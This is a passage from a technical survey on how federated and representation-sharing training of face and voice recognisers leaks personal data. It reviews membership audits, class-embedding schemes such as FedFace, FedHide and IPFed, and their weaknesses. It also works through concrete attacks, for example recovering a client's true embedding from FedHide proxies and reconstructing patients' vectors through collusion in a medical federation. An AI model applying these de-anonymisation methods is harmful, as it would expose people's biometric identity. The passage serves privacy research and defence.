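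Tests that could expose a patient could also help a person show that a company had used her voice without permission. Chen and colleagues list users, regulators, developers and attackers among those who might apply their method. The tests could also help check whether a deletion worked, for instance after a developer tries to make a recogniser forget one speaker, as *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) proposes.

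An audit has to keep false accusations rare, and its value depends on how many of the people tested were in the training data. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether a speaker recogniser was trained on their voices, and it was trained on ten of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test would wrongly flag about one person. Against the ECAPA-TDNN in *SLMIA-SR*, it would correctly identify three or four of the ten, so roughly 77% of its accusations would be correct. Against RawNet3, it would identify one of the ten about half the time, and only 36% of its accusations would be correct.

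A negative result is weak evidence in either case, because the test misses 66% of members in the first and 94% in the second. So a company could not use one to show that it had left someone out of the training data.

*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) found that a single audio sample gives a weak signal in models trained on large and varied data, but that combining many works by one artist gives a usable test. People whose recordings all come from one archive could pool them in the same way if they only need to show that a company used the archive. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) applied dataset-level testing to face recognition models trained on computer-generated faces. Its attack identified the generated dataset used to train every model tested and, in 54.5% of cases, also the real-face dataset used to train the generator. Neither result shows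 that a particular person's face was in the data.

Teixeira and colleagues note that differential privacy, which protects people against membership attacks, also makes it harder to audit what data a model was trained on. If a company took recordings without permission and trained on them with differential privacy, the people recorded would be less able to prove that their recordings were used.

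## Sharing one vector per person in federated verification

It is hard to train a verification model by federated averaging because the model learns to tell people apart by comparing them, and a phone usually holds photographs or recordings of only its owner. Several methods solve this by having each phone share its class embedding, the single vector that represents its owner during training, or a disguised version of it. A class embedding exists only to represent that person, unlike a model update, which reveals a person only as a side effect of training.

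### Why everyone ends up at the same point

Yu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels*, describe a typical training loss. Leaving out constant weights, for a sample x from person y it is

L = d(f(x), w_y)² + Σ_{c≠y} max(0, ν − d(f(x), w_c))²

where f(x) is the network's embedding of the sample, w_c is the class embedding of person c and d is a distance. The first term pulls the sample towards its own person's class embedding. The second pushes it away from everybody else's until the distance is at least ν.

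A phone that has only its owner's class embedding can compute only the first term. The easiest way to minimise that term is to give every input the same embedding. If the network outputs (1, 0) for every face, and every class embedding is (1, 0), then every phone has a loss of zero and the model accepts any face as a match for any person.

This collapse also happens in practice. Yu and colleagues trained with the first term alone on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and got about 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. *FedFace* (Aggarwal, Zhou and Jain, 2021) started with a good face recogniser and continued its training on 1,000 simulated phones, each holding one person's images. The recogniser's accuracy on LFW fell from 99.15% to 68.88%.

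A simple remedy is to give each client a random class embedding that never changes. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the classes start far apart and stay there. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, this gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for ordinary training. The method worked much less well when there were many classes or the network was already good. On a collection with 670,000 product labels, Yu and colleagues got 4.3% with fixed random vectors and 35.2% with ordinary training. In the face experiment, which used the IJB-A collection of photographs and video frames, fixed random vectors lowered the share of same-person pairs recognised from 81.4% to 70.1% at a false-match rate of 0.1%.

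### Sending the true class embedding to the server

Yu and colleagues instead have the server keep the class embeddings apart. Their method is called Federated Averaging with Spreadout, or FedAwS, and each round has four steps:

1. The server sends each client the current network and that client's own class embedding.
2. The client trains both on its own data, using only the first term of the loss.
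3. The client returns both.
4. The server averages the networks. It keeps the class embeddings separate and moves apart any two that are closer than ν, by reducing

Σ_c Σ_{c'≠c} max(0, ν − d(w_c, w_c'))²

Keeping class embeddings far apart works because a sample close to its own class embedding must then be far from the others. Yu and colleagues prove that if samples lie at an average distance ε from their own class embedding, and the closest two class embeddings are ρ apart, then at most a fraction 2ε/ρ of samples can be closer to a wrong class embedding than to their own. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, that is 20%.

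FedFace applies the method to faces. Its main addition is to start each phone's class embedding at the average of its owner's face embeddings. After 200 rounds, the model recognised 83.8% of same-person pairs on IJB-A, up from 81.4% before federated training and close to the 84.2% that central training reached. Without the spreading step, the figure was 34.2%. However, *FedFR* (2021) reports that a re-implementation of FedFace, tested with 100 clients, overfitted the local data and did worse than the model it started from.

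Both methods hide each class embedding from other clients, since it could identify the user, but reveal it to the server. In FedFace, this gives the server nearly everything it needs for face recognition. The class embedding starts as an average computed with a network the server supplied and changes only slightly in the first round, so the server can compare it with any photograph. Ordinary secure aggregation cannot hide these vectors, because the server needs each one individually to measure the distances between them.

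### Secret codewords and rotated vectors

Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning of User Verification Models Without Sharing Embeddings*, avoid sending the class embedding. Their method, FedUV, gives each client a target that is certain to be far from all the others:

1. The server sends each client a unique ID of 32 bits.
2. The client adds at least 32 random bits, which it keeps secret.
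3. An error-correcting code expands all these bits into a codeword v, a list of c entries that are each +1 or −1. Such codes guarantee that any two codewords differ in many positions.
4. The client trains the network so that its output z, rescaled to length √c, matches the codeword. The loss is max(0, 1 − (v · z)/c).

Two codewords of length c that differ in h positions have a cosine similarity of 1 − 2h/c. In the longest code tested, with 511 entries, any two codewords differ in at least 175 positions, so their similarity is at most 0.32. In the shortest, with 127 entries, they differ in at least 21 positions, so their similarity is at most 0.67. Longer codes gave better verification.

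Hosseini and colleagues tested FedUV on 1,000 speakers, 1,000 faces and 1,000 people's handwriting. It performed about as well as FedAwS, although ordinary training with shared class embeddings did better in most cases.

A codeword contains no information about its owner's face or voice, but someone who has both the codeword and the trained model can test whether a new recording comes from the owner, just as the phone does. The model update might reveal the codeword. By the gradient formula given earlier for a single layer, row i of the last layer's gradient is the layer's input multiplied by −vᵢ/c, if we ignore the rescaling. Rows where the codeword has +1 therefore point in the opposite direction from rows where it has −1, and the server can use the ID it issued to tell which rows are which. Rescaling blurs this pattern only slightly early in training, when the output still has little in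 common with the codeword. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that FedUV inherits the leakage of ordinary updates and suggest secure aggregation or added noise. Secure aggregation suits FedUV because the server never needs an individual client's vector.

Random codewords also ignore how similar people are, so the targets for two sisters with similar voices are as far apart as those for two strangers. Kaga, Suzuki and Takahashi (2023) argue in *IPFed* that this makes the model less accurate, so they keep FedFace's spreading step and disguise the class embeddings. In each round, a second, separately managed server generates a random orthonormal matrix R and sends it to every client. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Each client sends R·w instead of its class embedding w. The training server moves the disguised vectors apart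 and returns them, and each client multiplies its own by R⁻¹ to undo the disguise.

For example, a quarter turn changes (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), but their cosine similarity stays at 0.6. The training server can therefore do the same work as in FedFace without seeing the original vectors. In Kaga and colleagues' tests on IJB-A, IPFed recognised 75.7% of same-person pairs, FedFace 74.8%, and a version with fixed class embeddings 72.7%. The starting network already recognised 74.2%, so no method gained much.

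The privacy argument assumes that an attacker controls only one of the servers or one client. But every client receives the same R, so whoever runs the training server could enrol one phone, obtain R, and recover everyone's original vector. Even without R, the server can measure how similar the clients' owners are to each other, which could suggest that two phones belong to the same person. Kaga and colleagues measured only accuracy and tested no attacks.

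### Hiding among neighbours

Park and Yun (2024), in *FedHide*, let the clients push people apart themselves. Each client sends the server a substitute for its class embedding, called a proxy, and the server passes all the proxies on to all the clients. With C clients, client c minimises

L = (1 − w_c · f(x))² + (λ / (C − 1)) · Σ_{c'≠c} (1 + w_c · w̄_{c'})²

where w_c is its true class embedding, w̄_{c'} is the proxy of client c', and all the vectors have length 1. The first term pulls samples and the class embedding together. The second pushes the class embedding away from other people's proxies, with λ set to 10.

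To make its own proxy, the client finds the K proxies closest to its true class embedding, averages them and rescales the average to length 1. Calling the result n_c, the proxy is

w̄_c = [α w_c + (1 − α) n_c] / ‖α w_c + (1 − α) n_c‖

The weight α controls how much of the true vector remains in the proxy. At α = 1 the client sends the true vector, while at 0.1 most of the proxy comes from the neighbours. Other clients can still use the proxy, because moving away from a person's neighbours generally means moving away from that person too.

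The methods expose different things to different parties, in addition to the model update that every client sends.

| Method | What the server receives | What other clients receive |
|---|---|---|
| FedAwS, FedFace | True class embedding | Nothing |
| FedUV | Nothing beyond the ID it issued | Nothing |
| IPFed | Rotated class embedding | Nothing |
| FedHide | Proxy | Proxy |

To measure leakage, Park and Yun assume that the attacker has everybody's true class embedding and matches each proxy to the closest one:

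leakage = (1/C) · number of clients c for which w_c is the true class embedding most similar to w̄_c

This is a rank-1 identification rate in a gallery of all the clients. FedAwS sends the true vectors, so its leakage is 100% by definition.

The researchers trained models from scratch on 1,211 speakers from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech, and 8,631 people from VGGFace2. Each client had one person's data, about 122 clips or 362 photographs. They measured the EER on 40 other speakers and 500 other faces. They compared FedHide with Gaussian noise, where the client adds a random number with standard deviation σ to each entry of its class embedding. All figures in the table are percentages. Where two values of K appear, the first is for voices and the second for faces.

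| Method | Voice EER | Voice leakage | Face EER | Face leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAwS | 12.3 | 100 | 9.5 | 100 |
| FedHide, α = 0.1, K = 5/10 | 12.0 | 37.0 | 10.4 | 27.0 |
| FedHide, α = 0.1, K = 10/20 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 10.5 | 18.9 |
| FedHide, α = 0.01, K = 10/20 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 12.3 | 0.4 |
| FedHide, α = 0.01, K = 20/50 | 15.0 | 0.8 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 14.9 | 99.3 | 12.4 | 93.8 |
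| Noise, σ = 0.2 | 18.1 | 34.1 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 21.3 | 6.9 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 25.5 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 0.4 |

With voices, FedHide reduced leakage from 100% to 27.8% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Its EER of 11.9% is slightly below FedAwS's 12.3%, but the difference is within the variation between the three training runs. Reducing leakage to 1.5%, at which the attacker correctly matched about 18 of the 1,211 speakers, raised the EER to 14.3%. With faces, every setting reduced accuracy somewhat. Even the low leakage figures are well above chance, which is 0.08% for voices and 0.01% for faces.

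Gaussian noise did much worse than FedHide at similar leakage. At about 1% leakage, the voice EER was 25.5% with noise and 15.0% with FedHide. Noise is so harmful because it affects all 512 entries of the vector. At σ = 0.1 it is already about 2.3 times as long as the class embedding, and it pushes the proxy in a random direction. FedHide keeps the proxy in a useful region by moving it towards people who resemble the owner.

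### What the leakage measure misses

Suppose a client's true class embedding is (1, 0), its only neighbour is at (0.6, 0.8), and α is 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 · (1, 0) + 0.9 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.72), and rescaling it gives a proxy of about (0.66, 0.75). If the neighbour's true class embedding is also (0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the proxy is over 0.99, so the measure counts no leak, even though the proxy's similarity to the client's own true class embedding is 0.66.

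Most of that similarity comes from the neighbour, which had a similarity of 0.6 to the client before mixing. But the proxy still shows roughly where the client lies among the others. If the other 1,209 speakers are further from the proxy, the client comes second in the attacker's list, and an investigator who checks the first ten names will find the client. The proxy may also reveal traits the client shares with the neighbours, such as gender or accent.

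This affects the comparison between methods in Park and Yun's results on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 kinds of object. At the same average similarity between true vectors and proxies, FedHide has much lower leakage than Gaussian noise. When that average was 0.14, leakage was 32.1% with Gaussian noise and 9.6% with a FedHide setting. The FedHide proxies were no further from their true vectors on average, but their neighbours were closer and served as decoys. Decoys help against an attacker who picks the best match from a full list, but they help less against one who has recordings of a single suspect and only checks whether a proxy is unusually similar to those recordings.

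An attacker may also be able to undo the mixing. Everyone in the federation receives the proxies, and the server normally knows α and K because it sets up the training. In the example, the attacker knows that 0.1 · w + 0.9 · (0.6, 0.8) points in the direction of the proxy and that w has length 1. Only two vectors satisfy both conditions, (1, 0) and roughly (0.12, −0.99). The second points away from the supposed neighbour, so the attacker chooses the first and recovers the exact class embedding, even though the measured leakage is zero.

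With real data, the attacker would have to work out which K proxies the client used. The attacker could start with the proxies closest to the client's own, since they make up most of the mixture, and then check whether those K proxies are the recovered vector's nearest neighbours. Small errors would matter because the calculation magnifies them about tenfold at α = 0.1 and a hundredfold at α = 0.01.

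### Watching for many rounds

The leakage figures are for an attacker who sees one proxy per person, but during training each speaker's client sent about 500 proxies and each face client about 400. The neighbours' proxies change over time, while the true class embedding probably changes little towards the end of training, so each new proxy gives the attacker another equation with nearly the same unknown. Park and Yun concede that an attacker who keeps monitoring the exchange might recover the true embedding this way, and that they prove no privacy guarantee.

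Gaussian noise is also vulnerable to repeated observation, and the attack is simpler. If the client adds fresh noise each time, the attacker can cancel most of it by averaging the proxies. At σ = 0.3, a single proxy has a similarity of about 0.15 to the true vector. The average of 50 proxies would have a similarity of about 0.72 if the true vector did not change.

An attacker could also use the model update to look for the true vector. The error signal at the network's output in FedHide's loss depends on w_c, so the update contains information about the class embedding that the proxy is meant to hide. Park and Yun tested gradient matching on only four CIFAR-100 pictures. They measured how closely the rebuilt pictures resembled the originals, but did not test whether the attacker could recover the class embedding.

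A client that holds data on many people can provide a formal privacy guarantee with less noise. *Improving Federated Learning Face Recognition via Privacy-Agnostic Clusters* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) has each client average the class embeddings of at least 512 similar people and add noise to the average. Replacing one person can move this average by at most 2/512, compared with 2 for a single vector, so the same protection requires about 1/512 as much noise. On one test, the method recognised 9.6 percentage points more same-person pairs than conventional federated learning at a false-match rate of 0.01%. A phone with one owner cannot use this method because it has no group to average over.

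### Can anyone invert a class average?

Some researchers doubt that class embeddings need protection at all. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout*, have clients share the average feature vector of each class. They tried three reconstruction attacks on averages from CIFAR-10 and obtained no recognisable pictures. They give three possible reasons:

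- A short feature vector contains much less private information than a gradient.
- An average conceals what is particular to each picture.
- The many nonlinear steps in a deep network are hard to reverse.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions. According to *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024), a reconstruction showed no detail of the original picture, and "at most, the class might be guessed". In *PROTEAN* (2025), where the classes are types of network attack, an attacker could reconstruct the average profile of a type but not individual records.

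These findings are reassuring only when a class contains many different things. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, each client had 1,000 pictures from two classes, so one vector averaged about 500 pictures of, for example, different ships, and did not correspond to any particular ship. If all 500 pictures showed one woman, the average would keep mainly her face, as in the averaging step of George and colleagues' projection. When each class is one person, an attacker who guesses the class also identifies that person.

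The other two reasons are also weaker for faces. Xu and colleagues used small networks that only had to separate ten kinds of object and could discard most other detail. But a face recogniser has to keep the features that distinguish individuals. The template inversion attacks described earlier succeeded despite short embeddings and deep networks.

Other researchers do treat class vectors as sensitive. Meng and colleagues keep individual class embeddings on the client because earlier work showed that such embeddings can reveal private information. *PPFPL* (2025) states that traditional attacks cannot recover training data from class vectors, but cites a newer attack that can.

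None of the experiments on FedFace, IPFed or FedHide tested whether a face can be rebuilt from a person's class embedding. A test could apply template inversion to the vectors that a FedFace server receives and compare the results with other photographs of the same people. The inversion would probably succeed, since those vectors start as averages of ordinary face embeddings. Even if it failed, the server could match the vectors directly to known photographs.

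## Leakage under centralised, federated and representation-sharing training

The attacks described so far do not show whether pooling recordings, exchanging updates or exchanging vectors leaks least, because they targeted different objects, used different data and assumed different attackers.

A fair comparison uses the same people's data under every scheme, gives the attacker the same vantage point and prior knowledge, and compares models that are equally accurate. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Sharing Models or Coresets*, trained a model on records of the places people had visited. After 33 rounds of federated training, the model was 65.9% accurate and a membership attack was right 57.4% of the time. After 100 rounds, the model was 70% accurate and the attack was right 73.8% of the time. A scheme that produces a worse model may therefore look more private only because the model has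 learned less.

### During training and afterwards

A model can leak information both during training and once it is finished, and federated learning need not change the finished model. Suppose one client has a single example with a gradient of 2, and another has three examples with an average gradient of 6. The weighted average is (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4, or 5, which is also the average gradient over the four pooled examples. If clients take one step per round on all their data, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments, federated training produces the same model as central training. An outsider who obtains the model can then learn the same things from it either way, so the person-level membership tests described earlier would work equally well. Taking many local steps changes the model somewhat, but averaging the results is not designed to remove traces of individuals.

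In representation sharing, a model trained on uploaded vectors can reveal only what the vectors contained, so anyone who already has the vectors learns nothing new from it. The encoder is an exception if a client trained it on private data and then gave it to everyone, because the encoder itself can leak membership in that data.

### What watching many rounds adds

An attacker who watches training can test a record in every round instead of once, so weak signals add up. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr designed an early attack of this kind in 2019. For each round, their attack network receives the record's correct label, the model's output and loss, the activations of the hidden layers, and the gradient the record produces in each layer. Small networks process these inputs separately, and a final network combines the results into a probability of membership. Lu and colleagues reused the attack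 with five rounds spread evenly over training, taking gradients and activations only from the end of the network. The attack has to learn from records whose membership is already known. In the location experiment, the attacker knew 1,750 members and 1,750 non-members, far more than most real attackers would know.

Zhu, Li and colleagues, in *FedMIA* (2025), avoided this requirement by using the other clients for comparison. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that has a record and wants to know whether a particular client trained on it:

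1. Compute the gradient ∇ℓ that the record would produce on the global model, and compare it with each client's update u:

M = cos(u, ∇ℓ)

2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of M over all the other clients, after removing extreme values. This shows how similar an update usually is when the client does not have the record.
3. Convert the suspected client's similarity into a score, Φ((M − μ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.
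4. Average the scores over all rounds, and report membership if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the other clients' similarities have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004. A similarity of 0.012 is half a standard deviation above the mean and scores 0.69, which many non-members would also reach in a single round. But over 300 independent rounds, a non-member's average score would rarely be more than 0.05 away from 0.5, so a record that averaged 0.6 would stand out clearly. Real rounds are not independent, because each client trains on the same data throughout, so averaging helps less in practice.

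Zhu and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients and 300 rounds on CIFAR-100, a set of object pictures, and DermNet, a set of skin disease photographs. The table shows the percentage of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for two types of network.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | DermNet, AlexNet | DermNet, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (Blackbox-Loss) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
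| Similarity to the gradient (Grad-Cosine) | 7.3 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| Averaged similarity (Avg-Cosine) | 54.7 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 19.9 |
| FedMIA, using similarity | 67.0 | 68.7 | 62.3 | 31.8 |

If Avg-Cosine averages over rounds, as its name suggests, then most of the improvement comes from observing many rounds, and the rest comes from the comparison with other clients. The improvement looks much smaller when measured by AUC. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, AUC rose only from 0.80 for Grad-Cosine to 0.89 for FedMIA, while the share of members found rose from 5.5% to 68.7%. The attack improved during most of training and then weakened slightly, perhaps because later rounds carry less information about individual records.

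More clients made the attack stronger, since the server had more updates to compare. More local training also strengthened it, although such training makes reconstruction from gradients harder. A phone that takes hundreds of local steps may therefore be fairly safe from reconstruction but still reveal which records it trained on.

The rate reached 98% to 99% when each client had only a few kinds of picture, which made the source easier to guess. If one client has nearly all the pictures of whales, for example, a whale picture probably came from that client. Phones with one owner are an extreme case, because a server operator who knows who is in a photograph already knows which phone it probably came from.

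Zhu and colleagues also attacked a system whose clients share learned embeddings that guide an image generator. On CIFAR-100, FedMIA found only 3.0% of members. This does not show that embeddings leak less than updates, because the model and task also differed. The generator could use the uploaded embeddings to produce images that closely resembled the pictures the attack had identified as members.

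### Models, summaries and synthetic data

*A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorts federated methods by what the clients exchange. Clients may share models, synthetic data that stand in for their real data, or "knowledge", which includes layer activations and predictions on common examples. According to Shao and colleagues, sharing knowledge keeps attackers from obtaining the clients' models and reduces traffic, but may lower accuracy when clients have very different data. With synthetic data, accuracy and privacy conflict more directly, because samples that preserve more of the real data train a better model and also reveal more.

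Lu and colleagues compared models to coresets, which are small summaries that replace the full data in training. Their coresets contained averages of similar records, called centres, and a random sample of the records. Two clients each had half the data, and the attacker could read everything they exchanged. To attack a coreset, Lu and colleagues trained a neural network to infer a record's membership from its distances to all the centres.

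Besides the location records, they used shoppers' purchase histories. Neither dataset contains faces or voices. The table gives accuracies in percent, and random guessing would give an attack accuracy of 50%.

| Data | What clients share | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | Numbers sent (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Models, 33 rounds | 65.9 | 57.4 | 20.0 |
| Locations | Coreset of 1,500 | 65.0 | 55 | 0.7 |
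| Locations | Models, 100 rounds | 70 | 73.8 | 60.5 |
| Locations | Coreset of 3,000 | 70 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Purchases | Models, 30 rounds | 79.8 | 59.8 | 158.1 |
| Purchases | Coreset of 15,000 | 78.4 | 51 | 9.0 |
| Purchases | Models, 100 rounds | 83.4 | 72.0 | 526.9 |
| Purchases | Coreset of 30,000 | 83.4 | 100 | 18.0 |

The clients could match the best model only by making the coreset as large as the training set, which meant sharing all their records. At slightly lower accuracy, coresets appeared to leak less than models and needed far less traffic. The better scheme therefore depends on how much accuracy the organisation is willing to lose.

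The coreset figures are probably too favourable, though. The purchase coreset of 15,000 entries included 5,000 unaltered training records, a sixth of the training set. Lu and colleagues counted those records as already exposed, so the 51% refers only to the others. In another test, the coreset contained only centres and the models were about 75% accurate. The attack was right 51.9% of the time for these coresets and 55.4% for the models, a much smaller gap. For the location data, the difference between 57.4% and 55% could be due to chance, since the test used only 500 records.

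The attack on coresets may also have been weak. With centres alone, there was one centre for every two training records, so some centres probably consisted of a single record. A record at zero distance from such a centre was almost certainly in the training data, and a simple check for zero distances would find it. An attack accuracy close to 50% may mean only that the neural network did not learn this check.

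### With and without a server

In decentralised federated learning, clients train without a server. Each client exchanges gradients with a few neighbours, and repeated averaging spreads the result through the network. Supporters often call this more private because no single party receives everything. *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (Ji, Heusdens and colleagues, 2024) examines that claim, where "centralised" means federated learning with a server, not pooled data.

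They measured leakage as the mutual information between a client's gradient and what one observer sees, averaged over clients. A server that receives every gradient separately learns everything about each of them. Without a server, an observer sees only the neighbours' gradients. With n clients and m connections, average leakage relative to the server's is

2m / (n(n − 1))

If ten clients have four neighbours each, there are 20 connections and the ratio is 40/90, or 0.44.

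Secure aggregation reverses the order. A participant in the server-based system then learns only the sum of all the gradients, whereas a participant in the serverless system learns a sum over its neighbours, which hides each one less well. If the gradients are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the server-based leakage is

½ log₂((n − 1)/(n − 2))

bits for each number in the gradient. (The paper's version contains an additional constant that should cancel.) This is 0.085 bits for ten clients and 0.0018 for 400. Even the smaller figure would add up to about 1,800 bits over a million independent weights, while 33 bits are enough to distinguish one person among eight billion. The bits describe the gradient and may say little about the person, but the formula alone does not show that a sum is anonymous.

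Ji and colleagues then reconstructed images from gradients using three standard image collections, none of them a face collection, with ten clients in the network. Reconstructions were best with a server that did not use secure aggregation, worst with a server that did, and in between for the serverless versions, as expected from the formulas.

The analysis leaves out some of what serverless clients see. The formula counts only the neighbours' original gradients, but later exchanges also pass on mixtures from more distant clients. It also averages over observers, which hides how many there are. In the example with four neighbours, each gradient reaches four other participants unprotected instead of one server. Someone who trusts the server's operator but not the other participants would be worse off without the server.

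This partly explains why Pasquini and colleagues had concluded that removing the server brings no privacy benefit. Ji and colleagues point out that this conclusion rests on a single membership attack and on the assumption that the server is uncompromised. When they ran two membership attacks on training with and without a server, the results contradicted each other. The choice of attack can therefore determine which design appears safer, even when the data and observer stay the same.

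### Rebuilding pictures from shared representations

Studies of representation sharing often measure how closely a reconstructed picture matches the original. One common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(e)

where e is the typical error per pixel as a share of the full brightness range. An error of 10% gives 20 dB and an error of 1% gives 40 dB, so a higher value means more leakage. The other usual measure is structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures.

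*FedPix* (October 2026) applies such measures to several schemes on the same data, with ten clients. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The last two columns give structural similarity to the original.

| Scheme | What clients upload | Model accuracy (%) | Uploaded picture | Reconstructed picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Weights | 66.0 | – | – |
| Split federated learning | Activations | 42.1 | – | 1.00 |
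| FedDM | Synthetic pictures | 45.1 | 0.96 | – |
| FedSD2C | Distilled data | 44.2 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| FedPix | Small encoded pictures | 65.6 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

In split federated learning, an attacker with a copy of the encoder searched for an image that would produce the uploaded activations. The reconstructions were almost exact copies, at 32 to 39 dB across the four image collections, or an error of about 1% to 2.5% per pixel. Split learning produced a much less accurate model than federated averaging, so higher accuracy cannot explain the leak. FedDM's synthetic images were also nearly copies, even though Shao and colleagues define synthetic data as dissimilar to the originals.

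The dashes for federated averaging mean that the researchers did not run the reconstruction attack on it, so the table cannot show whether activations or updates leak more.

FedPix trains its encoder without giving the server any original pictures. The server enlarges the small uploaded pictures and trains a classifier on them. It then passes the enlarged pictures through the encoder again and adjusts the encoder to reduce

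L = λ · L_class + SSIM + β · PSNR

where SSIM is structural similarity and L_class is the classifier's loss on the re-encoded pictures. The encoder thus learns to keep pictures recognisable to the classifier while making them look different from its input. λ and β set the balance.

An encoded picture can look very different from the original and still contain the information needed to reconstruct it. A photographic negative, for example, scores badly on both similarity measures, yet anyone can turn it back into the original. The researchers therefore trained a decoder on pairs of original and encoded pictures from the same collections. On pictures of clothing, it raised reconstruction quality from 8.2 to 13.8 dB, which cuts the squared error by nearly three quarters. Across the four collections it reached 11 to 14 dB, still far below the values for split learning. A stronger decoder might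 do better, and the researchers give no limit on what an attacker could learn by combining a client's uploads from many rounds.

It is also unclear how much the two similarity terms contribute. Without them, the encoder's CIFAR-10 pictures were slightly harder to reconstruct, with a structural similarity of 0.36 instead of 0.42. Simply shrinking the pictures protected them poorly (0.83 before any attack), so most of the protection seems to come from the learned encoder.

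In a membership test on CIFAR-10, the attack was right 49% to 58% of the time, depending on the version of FedPix. That is reassuring only if the attack was strong. In the FedMIA experiments, the strongest attack found over 60% of members in models where the weakest found fewer than 1%.

### Adding noise to face representations

Chen, Qiang and Ruan (2022) used faces in *Adversarial Representation Sharing*. One participant trains an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses pictures into vectors and a decoder that restores them. That participant gives everyone the encoder, and all the participants share the vectors of their own pictures. A participant could attack the others by encoding their own pictures and using the results to train a decoder.

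To prevent this, each participant first trains a decoder D and then changes each vector z so as to make D fail. Starting from z, the participant repeats this step n times:

z ← z + (ε/n) · sign(m · ∇‖x − D(z)‖)

Here x is the original picture, and the gradient shows how to change z to increase the reconstruction error. The bound ε limits the total change to each entry. The mask m is a secret list of zeros and ones that keeps some entries fixed, so an attacker cannot easily train on vectors with the same kind of noise.

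In the face experiment, three participants each had 10,000 CelebA pictures. Without noise, an attacker could reconstruct faces with a quality of about 22.6 dB. With ε at 50, the quality fell to 9.9 dB, compared with 15.5 dB for random noise of the same strength, and the accuracy of a gender classifier trained on the shared vectors fell from 93.7% to 88.3%. With ε at 100, the reconstruction quality was 5.7 dB and the classifier's accuracy was 84.3%.

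How good this looks depends on the metric. At 50, the method beat two earlier ones on PSNR (9.9 dB against 15.4 and 12.3) but did worse than both on structural similarity (0.531 against 0.300 and 0.25). Neither metric measures whether a face recogniser could still identify the person. Chen and colleagues judged from example pictures that the faces had lost most of their identifying features, but did not test this with a recogniser or try to match the noisy vectors directly.

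The protection weakens as the attacker's mask gets closer to the victim's. In a test on handwritten digits, the reconstruction error was 0.119 when the two masks had no entries in common, 0.082 when half of them agreed, and 0.021 when all did. Chen and colleagues calculate that a random mask of 256 entries has almost no chance of agreeing with another in three quarters of its entries. But an attacker might be able to find the mask without guessing, because each participant uses the same one for every picture. The entries that receive noise probably vary more than they do in clean vectors, so comparing the two could reveal the mask.

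They also tried to hide gender and smiling while keeping the vectors useful for recognising high cheekbones, and report that attackers' accuracy fell close to 50%. This is hard to reconcile with the strong correlation between smiling and high cheekbones in CelebA (0.69). If the cheekbone classifier remained about 80% accurate, as it did in another of their tests at the same noise level, an attacker could guess that everyone with high cheekbones is smiling. By a rough calculation, that guess would be right about 70% of the time, so the vectors may still reveal who is smiling even though the attack failed.

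### A federation for diagnosing genetic syndromes

Real systems may combine several schemes. GestaltMatcher helps doctors diagnose rare genetic syndromes by comparing a patient's face with those of earlier patients. The original service relies on a central image database that many hospitals cannot legally contribute to. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (Ünal, Baykara and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage federated version.

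In the first stage, the hospitals train the face encoders by federated learning, with secure aggregation to hide their individual models. In the second, each hospital computes vectors for its patients and shares them in masked form. A central aggregator can use the masked vectors to compute the cosine distance between any two patients' original vectors without seeing them. It then answers a hospital's query with, for example, the syndrome of the most similar patient.

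Ünal and colleagues simulated 4, 8 and 16 hospitals, including a case in which no two hospitals had patients with the same syndrome. The federated service kept at least 90% of the central version's performance in every setting.

Training without sharing images would not have been enough to protect these patients, because the service still has to compare their faces after training. The encoders use ArcFace methods, and anyone who received unmasked vectors and a copy of the encoders could probably match the vectors to photographs or attempt template inversion. Secure aggregation protects only the updates, so the vectors need separate protection.

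The masked version still reveals how similar patients look to each other, and the aggregator also holds their syndromes. If two hospitals have pictures of the same person, those pictures might stand out as unusually similar.

If the aggregator cooperated with one hospital, it could learn much more. Suppose the hospital reveals that two of its patients have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the aggregator knows that an unknown patient's similarities to them are 0.8 and 0.96. The first similarity is the unknown vector's first entry, 0.8. The second entry, y, satisfies 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8y = 0.96, so y is 0.6 and the vector is (0.8, 0.6). For vectors with d entries, d suitable known patients are enough to calculate everyone else's vector exactly. A dishonest hospital could enrol public portraits as these known patients. The protection therefore depends on the aggregator and the hospitals not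 cooperating.

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The next table collects the strongest results from the main tests of each kind.

| Scheme | Observer | Attack | Best measured result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Outsider who gets embeddings from the finished model | Person-level membership | 33.8% of members found at 0.1% false positives | Voices, 1,222 training speakers (*SLMIA-SR*) |
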